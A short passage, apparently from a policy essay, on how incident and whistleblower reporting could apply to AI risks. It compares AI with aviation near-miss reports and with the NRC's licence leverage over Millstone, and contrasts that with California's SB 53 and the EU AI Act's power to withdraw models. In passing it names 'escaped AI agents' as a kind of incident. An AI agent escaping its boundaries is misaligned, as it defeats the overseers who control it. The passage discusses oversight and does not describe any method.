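Experience with reporting fraud and near misses applies best to skipped tests and escaped AI agents, because investigators can compare what happened with a rule or boundary. It is a poor guide to novel risks, where experts may disagree about whether a result is dangerous. A pilot's report of a near miss adds to decades of similar reports, which help analysts see a pattern, while an AI tester may be describing something nobody has seen before, in a model the company will replace within months.

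A nuclear plant can't operate without a licence, so the NRC could keep Millstone closed until the company changed how it treated its staff. California's Attorney General can seek penalties under SB 53, but the law has no licensing system to provide similar leverage. The European Commission comes closer to the NRC's power, because the AI Act lets it restrict a general-purpose model's availability in the EU or require its withdrawal. That would not stop a developer from using a dangerous model internally, where its staff may be the only people who know about the danger.
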